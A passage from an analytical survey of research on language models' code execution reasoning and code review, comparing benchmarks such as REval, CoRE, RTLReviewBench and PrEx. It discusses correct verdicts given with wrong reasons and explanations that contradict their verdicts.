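Those models learned to write traces, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, also tested models that had learned mainly from final answers. They inserted print statements into the programs of CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and asked each model to predict every printed value and then the output, all in one response. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 51.2% of the printed values and 75.2% of the outputs right. CodeReasoner-7B, which was trained for this kind of task, got 63.5% and 85.6%.

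This is close to a replay because the states and the output are in the same response. The two percentages count different things, since a program has about three printed values and only one output, but they still give a rough lower bound on how many values are wrong in responses that reach the right output. CodeReasoner-7B got 36.5% of the printed values and 14.4% of the outputs wrong. If every program had the same number of printed values, then at least 22% of all the values would be wrong ones in responses with the right output, even if every value in the failed responses was wrong. Some of these may be formatting errors, as the required format was presumably new to the model. However, Wang and colleagues put no print statements inside loops, to keep the traces short, so the comparison misses errors that cancel before a loop ends.

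As with expert reading, a wrong trace doesn't show how the model got the output. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a counterpart to *Show Your Work* in school mathematics, reports on models trained on worked solutions with a tenth of the words in some sentences shuffled. These models were nearly as accurate as one trained on clean solutions, although none of the solutions they wrote passed verification. Writing intermediate text can help a model reach an answer even when the text isn't a valid derivation, and the paper warns that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

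### Four questions about one run

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built an early set of state probes, called REval. It has 3,152 problems made from two existing collections of Python programs, one of single functions and one of classes. Each problem picks a statement in a program and asks four questions. For `g` with the input [3, 4, 5] and line 5, they would look like this, with the accuracy of the models that Chen and colleagues tested:

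| Task | Question | Answer | Average of 15 models | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does line 5 run? | Yes | 61.0% | 88.4% |
| State | What are the value and type of `total` after line 5? | 9, integer | 35.6% | 71.4% |
| Path | Which line runs next? | Line 3 | 19.4% | 57.7% |
| Output | What does the function return? | 14 | 61.8% | 82.6% |

Average accuracy over all models and tasks was 44.4%. Models predicted outputs far better than they predicted the states and paths that lead to them. More recent models do better overall but are still weaker on states and paths. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 84.5% on outputs, 72.4% on states and 64.7% on paths, using versions of the programs with print statements added.

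Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether each model's four answers fitted together. They argue that each task needs the knowledge tested by the one before, so a model shouldn't get a later question right after missing an earlier one. Their incremental consistency score gives problem *i* a value *s*ᵢ:

- 1 if all four answers are right
- 0.5 if only coverage, state and path are right
- 0.25 if only coverage and state are right
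- 0.125 if only coverage is right
- 0 for any other pattern

The score for N problems is (100/N) × Σ *s*ᵢ. For example, a model might answer four problems with four questions each. It gets everything right on the first, only coverage and state on the second, everything except state on the third, and nothing on the fourth. The *s*ᵢ values are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the score is 100/4 × 1.25 = 31.25. The model's accuracy over the 16 questions is 9/16, or about 56%.

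The average score was 10.3. GPT-4-Turbo had 42.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 20.6, and every model with downloadable weights was below 20.

These scores mostly reflect low accuracy rather than incoherence. A model that got all four questions wrong every time would be perfectly coherent and would score 0. Across the models, the correlation between consistency and average accuracy was 0.94. If GPT-4-Turbo's four answers were independent of one another, its accuracy on each task would give it a score of about 35, so its actual score of 42.5 shows some coherence, though not much.

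The assumption about the order of the tasks is also doubtful. In `g`, line 5 is always followed by line 3, regardless of the value of `total`, so a model can get the state wrong and the path right without contradicting itself. REval would still give it 0 for that problem.

Other path questions test a convention more than an understanding of the program. One question is which line runs after `largest = max(largest, j)` in a function that finds the largest prime factor of 15. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-34B answered with the `return` line, although the loop has more numbers to try. Even on the final pass, Python goes back to the `for` line before it leaves the loop. A model could know that the function returns 5, and why, and still get the next line wrong.

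### CoRE and "superficial execution"

The strongest claim from state probes comes from *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's output predictions still hold after the program is rewritten, and whether the model can also answer questions about the intermediate steps of execution.

The benchmark started with 1,044 problems from two existing benchmarks, for which seven language models wrote 7,308 solutions. Solutions were kept if they passed the tests, had some branching, and didn't share too many words with other solutions to the same problem. After experts checked the remainder, the benchmark had 60 problems and 255 implementations, about four per problem, with an average of 7.8 test inputs.

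To make the probes, Gao and colleagues recorded the programs' execution and gave five models the code and the record. The models had to find the most error-prone step and write a question about it, copying the answer from the record. One sample question, about a function that updates a list in place, is what value line 5 assigns to `arr[1]` in the second pass. Human experts removed faulty and redundant questions, leaving 243 probes. Gao and colleagues sort these into arithmetic, logic (such as whether a condition is true), state (the value of a variable that has changed many times) and boundary (what happens as a loop ends). Most probes belong to more than one type.

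The scores are defined for each problem and then averaged:

- **Strict output consistency** is 1 if the model predicts every output of every implementation correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- **Soft accuracy** is the share of the implementations for which it predicts all the outputs correctly.
- **Process fidelity** is the share of the probes it answers correctly. A strict version is 1 if all the answers are right, and 0 otherwise.
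- **The reasoning consistency score** is strict output consistency multiplied by process fidelity.

A model that correctly predicts every output for a problem and correctly answers three of the problem's four probes gets a reasoning consistency score of 0.75. If it gets one output wrong in one implementation, the score drops to 0.

Gao and colleagues tested eight models, first with a prompt that asked directly for the output and then with one that asked for step-by-step execution:

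| Model | Strict outputs, direct | Probes, direct | Strict outputs, step by step | Probes, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 18.96 | 87.91 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 9.73 | 82.42 | 67.60 |
| Claude-4.5 | 65.93 | 62.40 | 68.13 | 64.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 67.95 | 64.84 | 64.76 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 41.76 | 27.73 | 51.65 | 64.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.97 | 62.93 | 34.07 | 63.26 |
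| Claude-3.7 | 12.09 | 61.90 | 56.04 | 63.00 |
| Qwen-3 | 5.49 | 9.38 | 12.09 | 18.90 |

In the first row, GPT-5 reaches the right outputs without reasoning correctly about the intermediate states, a pattern Gao and colleagues call "superficial execution". They conclude that models often rely on heuristics instead of working through the program. They also found that models predicted outputs best for code written by models from the same family.

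(The strict scores are all multiples of 1/91. GPT-5's 84.62%, for example, is 77 out of 91. This doesn't fit a benchmark of 60 problems, so the results may come from a different version of it.)

### Does a failed probe mean a shallow prediction?

The table compares a strict, all-or-nothing score for outputs with a soft, averaged score for probes. That is why DeepSeek-R1, unlike GPT-5, seems to do worse on outputs (32.97) than on probes (62.93). Using the same kind of score for both is fairer, and it removes this reversal. DeepSeek-R1's soft scores were 84.43 on outputs and 62.93 on probes, and its strict scores were 32.97 and 24.18. For GPT-5 with step-by-step prompting, the soft scores were 96.77 and 64.93, and the strict scores were 87.91 and 26.37. On the soft measures, all eight models do better on outputs than on probes with either prompt. This supports Gao and colleagues, whose headline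 comparison understates the gap for most models.

But the instructions were also to probe the most error-prone step in each run, so some gap would appear even for a model that simulated every program honestly and made occasional mistakes.

The direct-prompt results for GPT-5 and o3 are hard to believe as measures of understanding. Claude-3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 predicted outputs much less reliably than GPT-5, yet they answered more than three times as many probes. o3 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem whatever the prompt. Asking it for steps barely changed its output score (83.52 against 82.42) but raised its probe score from 9.73 to 67.60. On the logic probes, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with a true-or-false question, o3 scored 10.48% with the direct prompt, whereas guessing on true-or-false questions would score about 50%.

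A likelier explanation is the format of the answers. The direct prompt tells the model to complete an assertion with a literal value and nothing else. The paper prints this prompt for outputs but not for probes. If the probe prompt was similar, GPT-5 and o3 may have completed the assertion with the function's output, or given the right value in a form that the scoring didn't accept. This is a guess, which reading a few dozen raw answers would confirm or rule out. Until someone does that, the 18.96 shouldn't carry much weight.

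The step-by-step scores are more credible but also odd. Six of the eight models, from Claude-3.7 to GPT-5, score between 63.00 and 64.93, although their strict output scores range from 34 to 88. These models may all fail on the same hard questions, or about a third of the probes may be unclear. Some of the sample questions refer to a step by its number in the recorded run, and a model that has never seen the record can only guess which step that is. The experts who checked the probes agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86), which makes unclear probes a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

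The most basic limit is that each probe is a separate question. A model may track `total` correctly while predicting an output, then get it wrong when asked about the second pass on its own. It may also make two errors that cancel out on the way to the output, yet answer the probe correctly. In the example with `g`, a probe about the second pass would test a fresh calculation and leave the wrong 10 in the explanation unchecked. Gao and colleagues could have checked some written steps against real execution, since one of their other prompts makes the model write out each line with the variables it changes, but they score only the output and the probe answers.

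There is direct evidence that models sometimes skip the simulation. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024, *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*) asked models to simulate sorting algorithms. On longer lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo stopped simulating and just wrote out the sorted numbers, which they call a "lazy execution regime". GPT-4 predicted the results of deeply nested loops better than the other models, but La Malfa and colleagues judged from its responses that it was often guessing correctly from patterns.

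Inferring a function's output from its purpose, without simulating its execution, is riskiest when the task is to judge whether the code is correct. "This function sorts its input, so the result is [2, 5, 9]" is a valid explanation if the function does sort, and most programmers would give it. If the function has a bug, the same shortcut produces a wrong output and a false explanation.

### Checkpoints in longer runs

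*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer programs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to contest problems. Each case has four tasks. In two, the model predicts the program's output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. In the other two, it predicts the values of a few variables during the longer run, at one point inside a loop and at another just after it. The model does each task in a new session, without tools.

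| Model, with high reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The long-run output and the state after the loop come from the same run, so the difference between the two scores gives another lower bound on how often a model correctly predicts the output but not the state. This bound is 54 of the 400 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly predicted 308 outputs and 254 states, and about 125 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

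With reasoning at the lowest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol got 46.2% of short-run outputs right but only 7.8% of the states inside loops. A model can therefore do poorly on states when it does little reasoning, which makes GPT-5's low direct score in CoRE a bit more plausible. It doesn't explain why Claude-3.7's direct score was three times as high.

One case shows how a model could get an output right without tracking states. The program reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total called `ans`. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 passes through the loop. Before pass 502, `ans` is 63,250 and two other variables are both 500. After the loop, `ans` and the output are both 251,502, and the other two variables are both 2.

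Writing out the first few passes shows that every 1 adds 2 to `ans`, while the 0s add 0, then 2, then 4, and so on up to 1,000. The total is 2 × 501 plus 250,500, or 251,502. This is a good explanation, but it contains almost no program states, so a replay script could compare only the final number. The paper notes more generally that a model may simulate the program, derive a formula or recognise an algorithm, and that accuracy alone can't distinguish between these.

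The gaps also don't separate the difficulty of tracking states from other difficulties. The state tasks alter the program, stop it at an unfamiliar place and require several values in a structured format, all of which must be right. The longer inputs change which branches run and how large the numbers are, as well as the number of steps. Across 2,397 Python comparisons where only the input changed, 528 outputs went from right to wrong on the longer run and 147 went from wrong to right.

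All of these models did badly on 30 of the 400 cases, which use one routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, with different inputs. The best setting correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about these cases and none of the 60 about program states.

### One statement at a time

An explanation of a program's run is valid only if its claims about individual statements are correct, so a model's accuracy on single statements affects the whole explanation. Roy and colleagues measured this accuracy on code from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java. They ran the projects' own tests or tool-generated ones, recorded the values at each statement, and asked 14 models about them. The strongest models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old.

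When the question covered a single statement from the start of a function, no model got more than half right for Python, and Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o mini got less than 30% right for C. With three statements, Claude 3.5 fell to 20% for Python and below 10% for C. Arithmetic and calls to library functions were the hardest, and adding the library functions' definitions to the prompt made little difference. Comparisons and assignments of constants were much easier, perhaps because a model can answer "what is `a` after `a = 3`?" by copying the value.

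Loops had a similar pattern. Models were better at predicting how many times a loop would run than at predicting the values after it finished, and that number is sometimes written in the code, as in `for i in range(100)`. Accuracy was higher on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a branch would run, although some smaller models did worse than guessing.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found the same gap between predicting which line runs next and predicting the variables' values. Without training on execution traces, Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next line correctly 53.8% of the time, the variables 26.9% of the time, and the complete next state 10.6% of the time.

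Newer models would score higher on these questions, though calculation was still the commonest source of error in later reasoning models.

Roy and colleagues also asked models for ranges instead of exact values. With three examples in the prompt, every model did better on ranges, but without the examples most couldn't apply the range definitions at all. An explanation such as "`total` stays small and positive" may therefore be more reliable than one that gives a figure for every pass, but it gives a replay script much less to check.

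## Code review verdicts that contradict or misstate their reasons

A programmer who learns that code is buggy needs the explanation to repair it. When models review code, some of their explanations support the opposite of the verdict they gave, and others give a false reason for a correct verdict.

### From accepting buggy code to rejecting correct code

Early work found that models approved too many incorrect programs. Gu, Li and Jain (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, collected incorrect programs that language models had written and that passed a weak check. Most of the models they tested mistook these "counterfeits" for correct programs. When asked to predict a counterfeit's result, the models often gave the correct program's result instead. Both errors would make sense if the models inferred a program's behaviour from its apparent purpose. Using a different model as the checker helped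 little, because one model's counterfeits confused the others just as much.

Two years later, most errors were instead rejections of correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models saw one program at a time with its description and judged it without running it. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation after the answer. The third, called Full, asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. Even with the first prompt, the models rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the benchmark. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones.

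The models in that study, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Mahmud (2026) tested 12 mostly newer models in *RTLReviewBench*, a benchmark of 114 pairs of hardware modules written in Verilog. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes a simulated test and the other fails it. In 97 pairs, the bug is a model's real mistake in writing code, and engineers wrote the other 17 bugs by hand. The best reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 97% of modules correctly. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

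Real bugs of the counterfeit kind are still harder to catch than artificial ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested a version in which a script had changed a single operator or value. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. The real bugs are in code that a model wrote to look right, while a script leaves one odd symbol in otherwise sound code. Even so, the 5.6% miss rate for real bugs is far below the rate Gu and colleagues found.

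### Reasons for rejecting correct code

An explanation for rejecting a correct program has to include something false about the program or the specification. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 such explanations by their main complaint. In 48.2%, the complaint was that the algorithm was wrong or missed a step, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description, 13.2% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as `<` where `<=` was needed), and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

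Mahmud found similar causes in hardware review, including invented timing requirements and objections to newer but legal syntax. Some rejections came from misunderstanding Verilog. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores it in an 8-bit slot. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote, with a reported confidence of 0.98, that the shift would cut off everything beyond the fourth bit. But Verilog widens the number to 8 bits before shifting it, so 1100 shifted by two places becomes 110000 and no bits are lost.

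Some verdicts are counted as errors only because the label is wrong. All 12 models rejected one module labeled correct because its output disagreed with one cell of the specification's table. They had read the table correctly, but the module had still passed its test. Jin and Chen acknowledge a similar risk in Python, where a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a short description. Some of the false rejections they report are therefore probably defensible.

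Running a model's proposed fix can test its reason for rejecting a program. When a model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, Jin and Chen ran both. If the two behaved alike, or if only the original passed, they changed the verdict to accept the original. This cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The filter runs the benchmark's own tests, which a correct program should pass, so the result is less impressive than it looks. A programmer who had such tests would have little need for the model's verdict. The idea may be more useful where tests are sparse, since a fix shows exactly which behaviour the model judged wrong.

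### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every bug, whatever reasons it gives, so Mahmud audited the explanations in all 1,309 cases where a model correctly called a buggy module buggy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each explanation alongside the specification, both modules and the output of the failed test, without knowing which model had written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. The explanation named the real defect in 1,234 cases, or 94%. It made a false claim in 50 cases, and a person who checked those 50 agreed with the judgment in 48. Another 23 explanations were too vague to name a defect, and two remained disputed.

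The judges could accept an explanation that only partly identified the defect, so 94% is closer to an upper limit on the share of valid explanations than a measure of it.

The figure also doesn't show how often reviewers reject buggy code without finding the defect. The 12 models judged 1,368 buggy modules between them and failed to name the defect in 134. They still answered "buggy" for 75 of those, or 56%. GPT-4.1, which rejected 59% of correct modules, failed to name the defect in 11 buggy ones and still rejected nine of them. A correct rejection from a strict reviewer is therefore weak evidence that it found the defect.

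Accuracy can mislead by rewarding a correct verdict given for a false reason. In one module, the specification requires everything to happen on the tick of a clock, but the buggy version resets as soon as the reset signal arrives. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected it, citing a construct that the language allows, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly saw nothing wrong with the construct, but it also missed the reset and accepted the module, its only false acceptance in the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 each scored a point despite their false claim, while Gemini scored nothing.

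Jin and Chen report a much lower rate of correct diagnosis, but their measure has problems. For buggy programs that a model had rightly rejected, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with two labels for the bug. One label gave the symptom, such as an incorrect output, a crash or an infinite loop, and the other gave one of six bug types, such as missing logic or a misused value. Explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the bug type in only 38% to 75%. Jin and Chen conclude that models can say what goes wrong much more reliably than why.

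Their own example of a mismatch doesn't support this. The task is to count the digits of a number, and judging from the explanation, the buggy program looks roughly like this:

```python
def count_Digit(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:
        n //= 10
        count += 1
    return count
```

A digit-counting loop has the condition `n != 12` but should run until `n` is 0. The model's explanation correctly identifies both the bug and the fix. But it summarizes the problem as "missing" digit-counting logic, while the benchmark classifies the bug as "value misuse", so the explanation counts as a mismatch.

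The part of the explanation that the paper marks as correct is less sound. It claims that the function returns a wrong result for all three test inputs. That is true for 12345, which shrinks to 1234, 123 and 12, so the function returns 3 instead of 5. But 11223305 eventually shrinks to 11, 1 and 0 without ever being 12, and 0 divided by 10 stays 0, so the loop never ends and the function never returns. The same happens with 4123459.

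The breakdown by bug type suggests that misleading labels aren't rare. Explanations matched the label 81% of the time for bugs labelled "missing logic", but 55% were mismatches for bugs labelled "excess logic". Almost any defect can be described as something missing, so a model that favours that wording will match the "missing logic" label but not the others.

The symptom measure is too easy to satisfy, because "This returns the wrong result" fits most bugs and can accompany any rejection. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 84% of the correct HumanEval programs, yet its explanations matched the symptom for 97% of the buggy programs.

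### Explanations that argue against their own verdict

Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each verdict contradicted its explanation, without judging the code. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that its explanation defended. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it accepted code that its explanation criticised. Jin and Chen conclude that the direction of the contradictions depends on the model.

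These percentages ignore how often each model says yes or no. The paper gives no contradiction rates, but its error rates and counts are detailed enough to estimate them. GPT-4o produced about 2,870 responses to the two prompts that ask for an explanation. Since it rejected nearly every buggy program and most of the correct ones, about 2,520 of those were rejections and only 350 were acceptances. The same calculation for three other models gives this:

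| Model | Acceptances | Share contradicted by the explanation | Rejections | Share contradicted by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 350 | 1% | 2,520 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,100 | 12% | 1,850 | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 770 | 15% | 2,170 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 215 | 33% | 2,730 | 1% |

All four models contradict 1% to 2% of their rejections, so GPT-4o is not unusual there. About 88% of its verdicts were rejections, and if its contradictions occurred at random, about 88% of them would involve rejections. The models differ in how often they contradict their acceptances. When Gemini, Mistral or Llama accepted code, a sizeable share of the explanations described a fault.

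The shares for acceptances are probably too low. They are calculated as if every response had an explanation, but the Full prompt requires one only after a "no" answer. If Gemini explained none of its acceptances with that prompt, the share among the acceptances it did explain would be about 22%.

The paper doesn't report whether the verdict or the explanation was right in each contradiction. With these prompts, Gemini accepted about 960 correct programs and 137 buggy ones, and about 129 of these acceptances came with a critical explanation. If most of those 129 programs were buggy, Gemini described almost every bug that it let through, and a reader of the explanations could have caught them. If most were correct, the verdicts were right and the explanations described faults that didn't exist.

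The evaluator is another weak point. The paper reports no human check of the evaluator's labels, and GPT-4o graded its own output in one of the five cases. In Mahmud's audit, both judges favoured explanations by models from their own family, by up to 9 percentage points.

Mahmud found far fewer contradictions, 15 in 2,736 responses. The standard prompt asked for a verdict, then a confidence score, then a short reason. One module was supposed to compute XNOR, which is 1 when two inputs are equal. Its formula, `~a ^ ~b`, instead computes XOR, which is 1 when they differ, because the two inversions cancel out. Gemma 4 answered "correct" with full confidence, then worked through the possible inputs and wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." GPT-4.1 mini called a correct module "buggy", then wrote that its initial assessment was incorrect and the code was correct.

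In both cases the explanation is right and the verdict is wrong. The model wrote the verdict before working anything out, and the format did not let it revise the verdict afterward. When Mahmud changed the prompt so that the reason came first, the models judged all 15 modules correctly, and no response contradicted itself.

### Verdict first or reason first

The new prompt both moved the reason ahead of the verdict and instructed the model to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. Three models improved by 11 to 16 percentage points, including GPT-4.1, which went from 69.7% to 86.0%. Most models that already reasoned at length changed little, presumably because their verdict came after some reasoning whatever the order of the visible fields.

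To separate the two changes, Mahmud tested the two missing combinations on the three models that had improved most, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Their average accuracy was:

| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict first** | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| **Reason first** | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Changing the order alone raised accuracy by about 8 points, even though the reasons stayed short. The median response from GPT-4.1 mini grew from 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 105. Telling the model to trace after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the responses without improving accuracy, but the same instruction before the verdict added another 5 points.

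Mahmud picked the three models that had gained most, so the 8-point gain isn't an estimate for models in general. Some of the gain also came from the models becoming more lenient. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3% of correct modules, but its false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8% of buggy ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, false acceptances rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. A team that worries much more about missed bugs than false alarms might not want the new prompt.

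This experiment helps to explain a surprising result in Jin and Chen's study, that asking for explanations made models reject more correct code. These are the shares of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
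| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Jin and Chen suggest that richer prompts elicit "deeper auditing behavior", which makes the models more conservative. But all three prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation can't have influenced it, and a one-word answer leaves no room for an audit unless the model does hidden reasoning first. Only the wording of the prompt differed when the models gave their verdicts.

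The Full prompt includes follow-up instructions only for a "no" answer, which may suggest that "no" is expected. It raised false rejections for every model on every benchmark. The middle prompt asks for an explanation with either answer. With it, false rejections rose sharply for GPT-4o and Llama, barely changed for Gemini, and fell for Mistral on all three benchmarks.

The study shows that asking for an explanation after the verdict, and especially for a fix, can make a model more likely to reject the code. It doesn't show that reasoning makes reviewers too strict, and Mahmud's results suggest the opposite for models that don't otherwise reason before they answer. This is an inference, since Jin and Chen did not test a prompt that asks for the reason first, and hardware modules differ from Python functions in many ways.

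### Making the reason a number

Judges of free-text explanations make mistakes. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by having the model give its reason as a number. In its task, PrEx, a model receives the numbered formal rules of a small C-like language and a program. The model must decide whether the program runs successfully or stops with an error. If the program stops with an error, the model must also give the number of the rule that produces it, such as the rule for division by zero. An answer scores only if both parts are right.

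Marinov and colleagues made five invalid versions of each of 491 valid programs, such as one that divides by zero and one with a `break` outside any loop. A model that always answered "error" would give the right verdict for five programs out of six. Requiring the model to identify the broken rule as well lowers the score for random answers to 16% to 18%.

The three strongest models, all open-weight, each made between 661 and 1,028 mistakes in 5,832 predictions on short programs written by people. Most were false acceptances, where the model said that an invalid program would run. Each model gave the right verdict but cited the wrong rule only 63 to 169 times, or in 1% to 4% of its correct "error" verdicts. On long, automatically generated programs, with a median of 786 lines, each model cited the wrong rule 597 to 1,003 times, or in 13% to 29% of its correct "error" verdicts.

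Exact scoring also has a labelling problem, because a model can identify the right error but cite the wrong rule. One five-line program calculates `156 % ans` when `ans` is 0. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B called it invalid and correctly identified a modulo by zero, but cited the adjacent, unrelated rule 24 instead of rule 23. Marinov and colleagues count this as an error, while noting that the explanation is essentially right. In most of the wrong-rule answers on the short programs, the model seems to have recognised the type of error but cited a nearby rule.

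In one variation, the rules swapped two familiar symbols, so `*` meant division and `/` meant multiplication. The three strongest models' accuracy on the short programs fell by 18 to 27 points, and models in general became worse at finding divisions by zero. Under the swapped rules `156 * 0` divides by zero, but a model that applies the usual meaning of `*` treats it as a harmless multiplication. The models in Gu and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they predicted what a program should do instead of what it did.

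### Security flaws

Researchers who study security vulnerabilities were early to score models' reasons separately from their verdicts. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight models, including GPT-4, on 228 pieces of code. Even when a model correctly identified a vulnerability, its reasoning was often wrong. All the models also tended to flag repaired code as vulnerable. *To Err is Machine* (2024) reports that the best models it tested reached a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 55%. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on vulnerable code and on safe code, so guessing gives 50%. Its manual analysis of hundreds of responses found errors at every stage of the reasoning, particularly about bounds checks, string operations and pointers.

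In *Beyond True or False*, ten models judged 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, and GPT-5 compared each stated cause with one that experts had verified. The models gave the wrong cause for 725 (30.3%) of their 2,394 correct verdicts. The rate was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

In one example, a function's `strncpy` call reads past the end of the source buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the function vulnerable, but blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` as "good practice". A programmer who trusted this report would fix the wrong line.

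The 30.3% figure may understate how often models give the wrong cause for vulnerabilities they detect. It is a share of all correct verdicts, including those where a model rightly called repaired code safe, and the paper's scoring scheme doesn't require the reasons to match in those cases. If they all counted as sound, the share for detected vulnerabilities would be higher.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims. Two security experts read what GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 wrote about 64 functions with use-after-free bugs, where a program uses memory it has already released, and about the repaired versions. The models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 60%, but they named the right type of flaw for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

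According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the results don't support this. The closest figure, 61%, is the share of false statements among Claude Sonnet 5's appeals to outside knowledge, such as citations of known vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5 made such appeals in 44% of its responses, and the other three models made almost none. Separately, 19% to 34% of responses relied on claims that the experts couldn't verify from the code, such as what another function does.

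Hu and colleagues then built an automatic auditor called VERA. The reviewing model fills in a structured record instead of writing free text. It lists the relevant variables and operations, notes whether each piece of memory is allocated or freed at each step, marks each type of flaw as present or absent, and gives a verdict. VERA checks the record against the source code and for internal contradictions, mostly using fixed rules. In one record, Claude Sonnet 5 listed a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, yet marked the code as free of null-pointer errors. VERA flagged the contradiction, but a language model that evaluated the whole record praised it for correctly describing the bug.

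VERA's check of whether the verdict fits the record failed for 64% of correct verdicts and 59% of incorrect ones. These rates are many times higher than the contradiction rates in the other two studies, partly because VERA's check is broader. A record also fails if it claims a use-after-free without listing the steps that would produce one.

The other checks also failed about as often for right verdicts as for wrong ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are right for the wrong reasons as often as they are wrong. A simpler explanation is that verdicts this close to chance are mostly guesses. Right and wrong verdicts would then come from the same process, with no reason for their explanations to differ in quality. The hardware reviewers in Mahmud's study were much more accurate, and their correct rejections usually had a correct reason.

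Another possibility is that VERA flags many things that have no bearing on the verdict, such as a variable missing from a list. To test VERA, Hu and colleagues planted errors in records and counted how many it found, leaving out anything it had flagged before they altered the record. This test shows that VERA catches most planted errors of several kinds, including every contradictory verdict, but it can't measure how often VERA raises a false alarm on a real record. Their finding that a language model reading free-form explanations misses 87% of the errors is in doubt for the same reason, since it assumes that VERA's flags are correct.

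## Equivalence arguments and explanations rewritten for a checker

Examples can refute a claim that two programs are equivalent, but they can't prove it unless they cover every input. Suppose a model says that two sorting functions are equivalent because both turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. The outputs and the verdict may both be correct, but the explanation is invalid because the verdict doesn't follow from it. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out that passing a test suite has the same limitation. An argument for equivalence has to cover untested inputs, usually through general claims, such as that two expressions always have the same value or that a loop preserves some relation (a loop invariant).

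### Two patches and one year

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Two patches try to fix how Django shortens a year to two digits when the year is before 1000:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # Patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # Patch 2
```

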